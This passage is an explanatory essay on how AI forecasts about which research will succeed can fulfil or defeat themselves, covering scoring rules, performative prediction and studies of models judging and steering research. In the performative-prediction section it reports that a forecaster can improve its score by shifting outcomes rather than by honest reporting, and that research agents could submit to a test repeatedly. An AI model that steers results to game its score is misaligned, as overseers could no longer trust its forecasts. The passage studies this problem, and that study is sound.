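# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating AI predictions about which research will succeed

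## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and how forecasts are scored

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true at least partly because somebody made it, and self-defeating if it fails for that reason. Sociologists and economists have studied both kinds for about a century, usually in bank runs, markets and elections. The same effects can occur when researchers ask an AI system which line of work is likely to succeed and then move people and money toward its answer. The forecast then helps cause the result that people later use to judge it.

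A research direction is any line of research that could get more or less effort, which includes people, money, compute and time. A hypothetical team of six is choosing between two directions, A and B. It asks its AI assistant how likely each is to give a publishable result within a year, and the assistant gives A 70% and B 30%. Five people then work on A, and the sixth works on B only on Friday afternoons. A year later, A has succeeded, B has produced nothing, and the team credits the assistant with foresight.

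The assistant may have some foresight, but the difference in staffing could explain the result just as well, since five people worked on A full time and one person worked on B only on Fridays. If the assistant had given the opposite odds, the team would have staffed B, B might well have worked, and the team would have credited the assistant with the same foresight.

### Merton's bank and Morgenstern's doubt

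The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using a parable about a bank. The Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a false rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumor to form a queue, the queue frightens more depositors, and within two days the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions of its return. He adds that the prophet then cites the collapse as proof of having been right all along, resulting in what he calls a "reign of error". Merton names the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote but does not pursue it.

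Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the initial belief to be false. This is hard to apply to research, because before anyone has worked on direction A, it is not obvious what would make "A will succeed" false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, instead requires the belief to be false or arbitrary, where arbitrary means that a different belief would have produced a different reality. Biggs also requires that someone in the process get the causal order wrong and think the belief merely reflected how things already stood. British drivers keep left because they expect each other to, but they all know this is the reason, so it is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

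By this standard, the team has lived through a self-fulfilling prophecy if reversing the odds would have reversed the outcome and the team thinks the assistant simply spotted the better direction. A team that knew it was choosing a bet and then working to make it good would have been following a plan instead. The looser sense of "self-fulfilling", in which the forecast need only have helped, covers both teams. Biggs acknowledges that a self-fulfilling prophecy is very hard to tell apart from a case in which A really was better and the forecaster noticed. Forecasters often do notice the better direction, so it is easy to mistake a self-fulfilling prophecy for good judgment.

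Two decades before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern was much more pessimistic about forecasting. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, he argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that affects the outcome being forecast. He concluded that this invalidated economic forecasts, and that the same problem applied to predictions about social life generally. His conclusion is too strong, because a forecaster can allow for the reaction to a forecast if that reaction is regular. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists under fairly mild conditions.

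### The response function and its fixed point

A response function, f, can account for how people react to a forecast. If a forecaster announces a probability p of success, f(p) is the real probability once people have heard p and reacted, so p should have matched f(p). If nobody reacts, f is flat. If confident forecasts attract effort and effort helps, f rises with p. If a confident forecast leads people to relax, or attracts so many rivals that they get in each other's way, f can fall as p rises.

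Suppose that for direction A

f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p.

Every ten points of announced confidence add two points of real chance. If an assistant announces 30%, the real chance becomes 54%, so the forecast is too low, while announcing 90% produces a real chance of only 66%. The forecast is correct when f(p) = p, and solving p = 0.48 + 0.2p gives p = 0.6, or 60%. This is the fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. A forecaster who started at 30% and kept correcting toward the real chance would go to 54%, then 58.8%, then 59.8%, and approach 60%.

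The 0.48 is the chance of success after the assistant has announced a forecast of zero, which presumably discourages people, rather than the chance if it had announced nothing. The curve f covers only announced forecasts, so even complete knowledge of f would not show how much the assistant's existence had changed the chance of success.

A straight line with a gentle slope crosses the line f(p) = p once. Steeper curves can cross it several times. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, bring Merton's bank up to date: a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the real probability of a run is

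f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The bracketed terms equal zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three are fixed points, and the newspaper would be accurate if it printed any of them. If it keeps correcting its forecast, it ends up at 10% when it starts a little under 60%, and at 90% when it starts a little over. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which number it should print, even though the choice matters to depositors. There can be several fixed points only if f rises faster than p somewhere, meaning that one extra point of announced probability adds more than one point of real probability. The formulas for direction A and the bank are illustrations and don't come from data.

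### Calibration, the Brier score and honest reporting

People score a forecast at resolution, when a later event or judgment settles whether it came true. A single resolution is very weak evidence of how good the forecast was, since a research direction with a true 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten. With many forecasts, people can check calibration, which is whether about 70% of the outcomes given a 70% chance happen.

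Calibration is easy to achieve without making useful forecasts. Suppose an assistant rates twenty research directions, ten of which will work. If it gives all twenty a 50% chance, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. A better assistant gives a 90% chance to ten directions, nine of which work, and a 10% chance to the other ten, one of which works. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its forecasts show which directions are more likely to work.

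The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, distinguishes the two assistants. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The assistant that always gives 50% scores 0.25 every time. The better one scores 0.01 on eighteen of its twenty forecasts and 0.81 on the two that went wrong, for an average of 0.09. In the opening case, the assistant scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on direction A and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on direction B. If it had reversed the odds, and B had been staffed and succeeded instead, it would also have scored 0.09 on both.

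Squaring the gap looks like a fussy choice, but it matters. Say a forecaster believes that a direction has a 70% chance and wonders what to report. Its expected score depends on the report as follows (lower is better in both columns):

| Reported probability | Expected squared gap (Brier) | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

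A forecaster that believes the chance is 70% does best under the squared gap by reporting 70%, whereas under the plain gap it does best by reporting 100%. Statisticians therefore call the squared gap a proper scoring rule. In the standard definition, from Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

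The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the negative of this score is the loss developers use to train large language models. Developers therefore already use proper scoring to train AI assistants, at least for the task of predicting text.

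All of this assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the predicted event. This assumption usually goes unstated, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, included it in a 1956 paper on paying for information. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij quote it as his assumption (iv) in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

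McCarthy (1981), in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, described the problem of paying a weatherman so that he reports his actual subjective probabilities. The client hears the forecast, picks an action, and receives a payoff that depends on the action and the weather. The forecast is meant to change what the client does, but it cannot change the weather, so McCarthy could reasonably assume that the forecast does not affect the event. When the client is a research team and the event is the success of direction A, the team's action helps determine whether the event happens.

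### Performative prediction: stable and optimal

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues took up the case that McCarthy had set aside, in the first version of their machine learning paper *Performative Prediction* (2021). They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), traces the word to the philosophy of language. Saying "I apologize" is performative in that sense because it makes the apology rather than describing one.

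In the standard example, a model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Medicine has both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe how a model's prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a prediction that a patient is at high risk of readmission to hospital can trigger the follow-up care that prevents it.

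When predictions affect what they predict, "the best predictor" can mean two different things. Let D(θ) be the data that arise when people act on a predictor θ, and let Risk(θ, D(θ′)) be the average loss of θ on D(θ′). A predictor θ is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower average loss on D(θ). A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each candidate is scored on the data that would arise if people acted on it.

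For a single probability, stability comes down to the fixed point. If announcing 60% leads to a real chance of 60%, then someone who looks only at the outcomes has no reason to prefer another number. Optimality is less intuitive, and the Brier score shows why. When the real chance is q and the announcement is p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is noise, which is largest for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome, and which a weather forecaster cannot change. But if q is f(p), the announced forecast affects both parts, so a forecaster can lower its expected score by making the outcome easier to predict. Older economic models did not have this problem because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, they assumed that perfect prediction was possible, and a forecast with no error cannot be improved by changing the outcome.

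Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. The coin's chance of heads differs from even odds by μ, plus ε times the announced forecast's own distance from even odds. The stable forecast differs from even odds by μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal forecast by μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.08 and ε = 0.2, the coin behaves exactly like direction A, and the stable forecast is 60%. The optimal forecast is 63.3%, but announcing it produces a real chance of only 60.7%. Although it overstates the chance by more than two and a half percentage points, the optimal forecast has the better (lower) expected score, 0.2393 against 0.2400.

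The difference is tiny because the influence is weak, and it grows with ε. If the chance had stayed at 60%, announcing 63.3% would have scored about 0.2411, worse than announcing 60%. The improvement therefore comes entirely from shifting the world toward a less noisy outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of getting a good score learning, which means fitting the world as it currently is, and steering, which means shifting the world to where it is easier to fit. A leaderboard that records only final scores doesn't distinguish between them.

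Stability also has a practical advantage over optimality because people can check it. In the test Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, one collects the data that arise once the predictor is in use, fits the best predictor to those data, and sees whether it is the one already in use. Checking optimality would require knowing how well every rival predictor would have done on the data its own use would have produced, and nobody observes those data. A research group can find out whether projects it rated at 60% worked 60% of the time, but it has no comparable way to find out what would have happened if it had rated them all at 80%.

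Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining settles on a stable predictor.

### Which research questions a forecast can reach

How much this matters depends on the slope of f, which can differ greatly between research questions that sound alike. For example, a team could ask an assistant at least four questions about a new optimizer, an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights during training.

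It could ask whether the theorem in the optimizer's paper is true. A forecast may change who checks the proof and how soon, but it cannot change the answer, so f is flat. This is Merton's comet. (Whether anybody will have proved the theorem by next summer is another matter, since proofs take effort.)

The team could ask whether the new optimizer would beat the usual one on a fixed test, if somebody runs both. Here f is nearly flat, because the forecast has little effect on which optimizer wins. It can still affect the result through tuning, since a team that expects the new optimizer to win may spend three weeks on its settings and an afternoon on the other's. Giving both the same amount of tuning, fixed in advance, would remove most of this effect. The question also needs the condition "if somebody runs both", because without it the forecast can change the answer by determining whether the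 comparison takes place.

Whether work on the optimizer will yield a result within two years is much more open to influence by the forecast, because the answer depends partly on effort. The slope is probably positive, meaning that a higher forecast makes a result more likely. Its size depends on how much the forecast changes effort and how much a lack of effort is holding the work back. Some directions need a new idea that extra staff can't produce on schedule.

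The question most exposed to the forecast's influence is whether the optimizer will become a leading approach. That outcome consists largely of other researchers' choices, and researchers who hear that everyone will soon be using something have a reason to start using it. This closely resembles the bank run, and f could be steep enough to have several fixed points. Biggs cites an experiment that found a similar effect in music, where listeners were more likely to download a song from a website if they believed it was popular with other users.

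This ordering is inferred from the ways a forecast could affect what it predicts, not from measured slopes. It fits a rough pattern that Fybish and Susnjak report across fields, in which feedback loops are common in product recommendation and medical diagnosis and less common in weather prediction.

The audience matters as much as the wording. If nobody sees a forecast of the optimizer's two-year prospects, f is flat, whatever the question. If one doctoral student reads it, it may change how that student spends the year, and if a funder reads it, it may determine whether the direction gets any budget. Unfortunately, the people who control the most research effort have the least reason to ask about the theorem, because they want to know whether the work will deliver results and whether others will adopt it.

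## What AI assistants predict about research, and who acts on it

AI models can predict the results of small machine-learning experiments much better than chance, though not well enough to replace running them. They do worse on the broader questions that teams and funders care about most, such as which of two research proposals is better. Researchers usually test this skill by collecting forecasts that nobody acts on. But in automated research systems, experiments are already often chosen based on a model's judgment.

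### Predicting one experiment at a time

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) took a middling solution from each of eight old competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the best model on a given dataset. They asked three language models for changes to each solution. Half the requests were for improvements, and half were for changes that would look reasonable but make the score worse. The model that proposed a change then wrote the code and trained the result, which gave 288 ideas, 269 of them usable. Five frontier models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change.

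The best forecaster was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the real changes (R² = 0.49), and it got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and got the direction right for 69%. Under a simple statistical model, the gain over the average idea from running a forecaster's top pick is, on average, √R² times the gain from running the best idea. For Opus 5.5 that is 70%, which is good enough to decide what to run first.

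The averages combine very different results across tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on telling dog breeds apart, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02 depending on the task. One of the dog-breed ideas was to increase regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. GPT-6 Astra had proposed it as a change that would lower the score. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. A team with a new problem would have trouble telling beforehand which of these tasks the problem resembles.

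Bansal and colleagues also found that all five models underestimate large changes. For ideas that improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an average improvement of about 1.2. Any imperfect forecaster will appear to underestimate large changes when ideas are sorted by how they turned out, because the largest changes are partly due to luck that nobody could have predicted. The gap is therefore not a good reason to scale up Opus 5.5's forecasts.

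A team choosing which ideas to run has only the forecasts to sort them by, so it needs to know how outcomes vary with predictions. For Opus 5.5, the slope of predictions against outcomes was 0.61. Multiplying that by the slope of outcomes against predictions gives R², which was 0.49, so the second slope is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. This means that when Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement averages about 0.8 standard deviations. The same calculation gives roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models, so for someone who acts on the forecasts, all five models' predictions are somewhat too extreme.

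Ashokkumar and colleagues forecast the results of social science experiments by simulating the participants' responses. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports in its related-work review that these forecasts tracked the measured effects well but systematically overestimated their size.

AI predictions are even less accurate in the natural sciences, and the models' confidence doesn't help identify the correct ones. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 405 expert-written questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all from papers that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the answers. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and a separate group of human experts about 20%. The models and this second group also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts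 were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

This difference matters more than the averages. A lab can use an adviser who is right only a fifth of the time if the adviser can tell which answers those are, but it can't do much with one whose confident answers are no more accurate than the hesitant ones. The models in SciPredict, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at telling which of their predictions are right.

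Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from machine-learning research runs, after showing them the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. They estimate that models have closed about half of the gap between simply repeating the last score and making the best possible forecast. Even the best possible forecast would miss slightly, because the same training run comes out a little differently each time. Jaffe and Sherburn put a lower bound on this noise by repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each.

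### Choosing between two ideas

Other tests have models pick the better of two ideas. In 2025, general-purpose models could barely do this. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two competing methods from conference papers had done better on the papers' own benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, and stronger models such as o3 did little better, even with a system that looked up related papers for them. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs. It reached 77% on 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended.

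The fine-tuned system also beat human experts. On 45 pairs from natural language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts on each pair. On a set of unpublished ideas, which the model could not have seen, it scored 63.6%.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports almost the same result from a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, trained the model on most of them, and measured 77.1% accuracy on the rest. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. The small model was much less accurate before training (the paper gives 30% in one place and 20.13% in another). In both studies, the skill came from records of which ideas had worked. If those records partly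 reflect which ideas received more effort, a model trained on them will learn that pattern too.

AI safety research often has no benchmark to beat, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how often AI models agree with researchers' preferences between research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them, with four rating each proposal. At first the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. When a revised rating was strongly confident, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable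 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A team that staffed the proposal with the higher probability could end up on a different project just because someone pasted the documents in a different order, which would make the forecast arbitrary in Biggs's sense.

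Human experts beat the models on TASTE, lost to the fine-tuned model in the study by Wen and colleagues, and did about as well as models on SciPredict. The samples are small, but the results probably differ partly because the tests define a right answer differently. On TASTE, the right answer is whatever experienced researchers preferred, which gives other experienced researchers an advantage. Nobody carried out the proposals, so even a perfect score would only show that a model can predict what researchers will want to work on, not what will work. Predicting their preferences is still useful if those preferences decide where effort goes.

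### How much feedback these tests contain

The AI forecasts in these tests could not affect the results, because nobody used them to decide what to run. In the clearest case, Bansal and colleagues ran every idea with the same 15-minute limit, whatever the models predicted. The coding agent received only the text of the idea, which did not reveal whether the idea was supposed to help. In a separate check on three tasks, they had two models implement the same ideas, and 58 of 66 ideas scored nearly the same both times. The response function f is therefore flat here, so a high forecasting score reflects foresight.

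The tests that use published results are a little less clean because people's expectations had already shaped those results, though the AI had not influenced them. Wen and colleagues drew each pair from a single paper, and papers usually compare the authors' new method with older ones. Authors have an incentive to spend longer tuning their own method, so a model could do well partly by learning to recognize it. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won, so the model wasn't simply picking the newer idea. But this doesn't show how much of the winners' advantage came from extra tuning.

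*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from earlier automated searches. A candidate counted as better if it, or any program developed from it, reached the higher score. But the earlier searches had put more work into candidates with good early scores, which gave them more chances to reach a high score later. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this bias and base their main claims on new runs instead. The team choosing between directions A and B had the same problem of unequal effort.

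Tests that score AI research proposals against future papers could later develop a feedback problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers published in those areas in 2026. On ideas, the proposals resembled the 2026 papers about 18% as closely as those papers resembled each other, and on the literature they cited, 26% as closely. Zhong and colleagues plan to keep scoring new proposals against future papers. If researchers read and adopt some of the proposals, the scores will rise even if the models get no better at predicting research.

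### When the model's choice decides what runs

An automated research agent can propose far more changes to a program than it can test. Several groups therefore have a model choose among the proposals before running any. Foster and colleagues had an agent write 15 candidates at each step and a model pick one. They had found language models unreliable at forecasting actual scores, so their model only compared candidates two at a time, in a knockout tournament.

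The agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for each, and was scored on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. It averaged 0.684 when it picked candidates at random, 0.711 when the model chose by reading plans and code, and 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best, without counting the extra time, gave 0.748. The model's choices therefore achieved about 40% of the possible gain over random selection without pilots and 70% with them.

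The random arm makes this stronger evidence than an accuracy score because it shows what the same agent would have achieved without the forecasts. A run with the model choosing beat a run with random choice about 59% of the time, but the confidence interval reaches down almost to 50%, so the advantage is not very certain.

Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, separated the value of having more ideas from the value of choosing well. They ran an agent that repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the edits that help. Each setup had 100 training runs, repeated with five random seeds:

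| How the agent chose its next run | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Propose one idea and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose several and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose several and run a judge's pick | 8.4% |
| Same, with a record of similar past attempts for the judge | 10.7% |

More ideas did not help without a judge. The judge helped, and it helped more when it could see how similar attempts had gone.

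A judge without such a record can become unreliable just as people start to trust it. On a benchmark of 366 pairs of changes from other automated research runs, Ji and Ding asked a model twice to pick the better change, reversing the order the second time, and counted a verdict only when the two answers agreed. Early in a run, 82.8% of the verdicts were right. After three or more successful changes, only 56.9% were right, even though the model's two answers agreed more often, on 85% of pairs instead of 76%. Showing the model a few similar past attempts and their results raised late accuracy to 83.5%. The late decisions may also have been harder for other reasons, since Ji and Ding could not randomly assign pairs to early and late stages.

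Systems like these act on the forecast automatically, running the chosen candidate and not the others. The forecast determines which candidates get a score, but it has little effect on the score itself because every run has the same budget. It also affects later proposals, since the agent builds them on the changes that succeeded. If the model rejects a good idea, the idea may never be tested, leaving no evidence that it was good.

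The main experiment in TasteVal gives the model even more control. Jaffe and Sherburn had one AI system design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, implemented them. They recruited 24 human experts to do the designer's job under the same conditions, with a budget of 40 GPU hours, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

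This is good evidence that a model can direct research effort well, at least on problems that give quick and clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also doesn't isolate forecasting, because a designer can do well by trying varied experiments and reading the results carefully, without predicting any of them correctly.

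### Steering toward the same few directions

A model can also influence research through what it proposes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested Anthropic's automated alignment researchers with and without assigned directions. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

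When the agents chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then started each agent on a different, loosely worded direction. The agents explored more approaches, improved faster and ended with a higher score. In this case, then, letting the agents decide where to look made the results worse. (The score itself needs some caution, since the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, and one of the best methods gave no clear gain when the researchers tried it on Anthropic's production systems.)

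The agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen, Qiu and colleagues had expected to fail. If the researchers had allocated computing time by their own expectations, those directions would probably have received very little, and the expectations would have looked correct. This is an inference, since they didn't run that comparison, but it is the most concrete example here of how acting on a pessimistic forecast could have prevented the results that proved it wrong.

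Advice can also change the direction of research without improving the results. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated research system twice on steering a simulated four-legged robot around obstacles. In one run, the agents consulted a "taste oracle", software that stores one human researcher's preferences and uses them to suggest what to try next. In the other, they worked only from a written description of the research program.

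Neither version clearly scored higher. The version without the oracle trained the best controller, which scored 90.96 on a scale based on the robot's success rate. Only the version with the oracle tried adjusting the robot's behavior after training. It did so in five experiments, while the other version did so in none of its 34. One of these adjustments raised an already trained controller's score from 87.54 to 92.43, the highest in the study, but Zhang and colleagues chose the adjustment's setting using the same test conditions they scored it on.

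The oracle's numerical predictions were often wrong, even when the designs it suggested turned out to be the best. Someone judging it only by the winning designs could easily have mistaken a useful source of directions for a good forecaster. A serious weakness of the comparison is that a different researcher operated each version. The oracle also reflected a person's taste, so the study shows that automated research responds to advice about direction, but not what effect a model's own preferences would have had.

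Larger studies suggest that models' own preferences are fairly narrow. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models and five ways of prompting them to generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. Each idea started from five existing papers, and the prompts asked for novelty. Tang and Yang converted the ideas and a matching set of human papers into vectors that represent their meaning, then measured the average distance between those in the same research area. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers overall, and less spread out in every field except mathematics.

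How much a 7.5% difference matters is hard to say, because distance between vectors has no natural unit. Part of the difference may come from the models' similar writing styles. Four of the five models were fairly small, but GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, so using a stronger model doesn't obviously solve the problem.

Tang and Yang also found that AI ideas stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human papers did (an average distance of 0.322 versus 0.410). The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the models started from all five papers, while a human paper counted as follow-up work if it cited just one of them. Some of those human papers would have been about something rather different anyway.

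Different assistants may also push researchers in the same direction. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed eight models the goals and results of recent machine-learning projects and asked them to choose each project's next step from two options, one from the project's own authors and one from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' option in both orderings for 45% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs, depending on the model. Random answers would do so for 25%.

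In 24 of the pairs, at least four of the eight models preferred the option the authors hadn't chosen, whichever option came first. When the models' choices differed from the authors', they often favored scaling the work up or testing it more broadly. The authors weren't necessarily right, and other researchers who tried some of the same pairs chose the authors' option only 61% of the time. But if models share preferences that the people doing the work do not, teams could converge on the same kinds of projects even when they consult different assistants.

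### The missing link is the human decision

None of these studies measured the whole loop, in which a stated forecast changes how much effort researchers give a direction and that effort changes the result. Foster and colleagues came closest, along with Ji and Ding, by comparing the final results of automated research with and without a model's choices. But their agents follow those choices automatically, while a human team can ignore them, dispute them, or follow them only when they match what the team already wanted to do.

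For human teams, the slope of f is still an inference. These studies measured how well models forecast and what they propose, but none gave researchers different probabilities for the same direction and recorded where they then spent their time. Tang and Yang's result has the same limit, since nobody chose projects from their 219,655 ideas. Whether AI assistants narrow what people work on depends on how many of the suggestions people follow, and which ones.

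## How a confident forecast can make a research direction succeed

Suppose a team does follow its assistant's advice. A 70% forecast affects direction A only through what people do differently because of it, such as running more experiments, bringing in a stronger researcher, building a tool, carrying on after a failure or reading the results more generously. Most of these changes make A more likely to work, but a generous reading only makes people more likely to agree that it worked.

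### More attempts, better staff and more patience

More attempts at a research direction make it more likely that at least one will work. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The second attempt adds 16 percentage points and the tenth adds fewer than 3, so a forecast has the most influence over directions that few people are trying yet.

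Assuming independence overstates how much extra attempts help, though, because attempts at the same direction tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 40% chance that A is a dead end, where nothing will work, and that otherwise each attempt has a one-in-three chance of working. A single attempt still works 20% of the time, but five attempts now give only a 52% chance of success. More attempts can never raise that chance above 60%, so a forecast of 90% could not become self-fulfilling, however many people believed it.

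A confident forecast should attract good researchers, since they can usually choose between projects and presumably prefer ones they expect to work. Better researchers raise the chance that each attempt succeeds. If a stronger group has a 30% chance per attempt instead of 20%, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts rises from 67% to 83%. That forecasts attract better researchers is an inference, and it would be hard to check afterward, because a strong group's success looks like evidence for the direction it chose.

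Forecasts also affect how people interpret early failures. Suppose two teams with different assistants work on A, the direction that may be a dead end. One team hears that there is a 90% chance A is workable, and the other hears 30%. Both try twice and fail. If both update correctly, the first team now thinks there is an 80% chance that A is workable, and the second thinks 16%. The first team will probably continue, and if A is in fact workable, three more attempts have a 70% chance of success. The second team will probably stop, and then it will never find out whether it stopped too early.

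A low forecast can therefore come true in much the same way as a high one. It leads to fewer attempts, less experienced staff and an earlier exit, so the direction produces nothing. In the opening example, one person worked on B on Friday afternoons. If that amounts to a single attempt with a 20% chance of success, B has an 80% chance of failing, even though at least one of five independent attempts would probably have succeeded.

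A mistaken forecast is easier to notice when it is too optimistic, because people who believe it try the direction, and their failed experiments are evidence against it. An overly pessimistic forecast discourages people from trying, so there is very little evidence of the mistake, and a neglected direction looks a lot like one that doesn't work.

### Tools that favor the chosen direction

A popular direction also gets software libraries, benchmarks and sometimes its own hardware. These make every later attempt easier, even for people who never saw the original forecast.

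In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Using examples from early computer science, Hooker argues that these lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the argument to the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. Most of a Transformer's computation is large matrix multiplications, which GPUs handle efficiently. Because it trains well on GPUs, people build more benchmarks, larger implementations and better tools for it, and invest more in it, which makes it even easier to use. Eventually the design can look theoretically inevitable, even though it is popular partly because it is convenient.

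Chip designers must forecast well in advance which calculations customers will want to run, and the chips they build then run those calculations efficiently. Computer Architecture Today, a blog about computer hardware research, describes modern chips as tuned to the commercial uses of deep neural networks, which makes an idea that needs a different kind of chip very unlikely to succeed. If AI assistants learn from past results which ideas tend to work, they will partly learn which ideas suit current chips.

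This advantage is real, unlike one based on rumor or fashion, because the favored method runs better on the machines people have. It also persists when two methods get the same GPUs, budget and tuning time. That comparison looks fair and removes the effects of unequal effort today, but one method may still benefit from ten years of work on chips and software that suit it.

None of this shows that a rival to the Transformer would have won on different hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* explicitly does not draw that conclusion. Testing it would be very expensive because somebody would first have to build the other hardware and its software.

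### What happened on either side of a funding line

The best measurements of what happens after someone is picked as promising come from science funding, where funders keep records of the people they turned down. A grant panel's ranking is a judgment of promise that affects who gets money, though it isn't quite a forecast about a research direction, because it rates a person and a proposal together.

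Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, also named the Matthew effect, in which a scientist's past success makes further success more likely. The effect is hard to establish from careers alone because talented scientists would keep succeeding even without it.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, got around this problem with data from a Dutch program for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. Committees scored the applicants, and those above a cutoff received €250,000. Applicants just above and just below the line had nearly identical scores, so winning was close to a matter of luck for them. Bol and colleagues then compared how the two groups did later:

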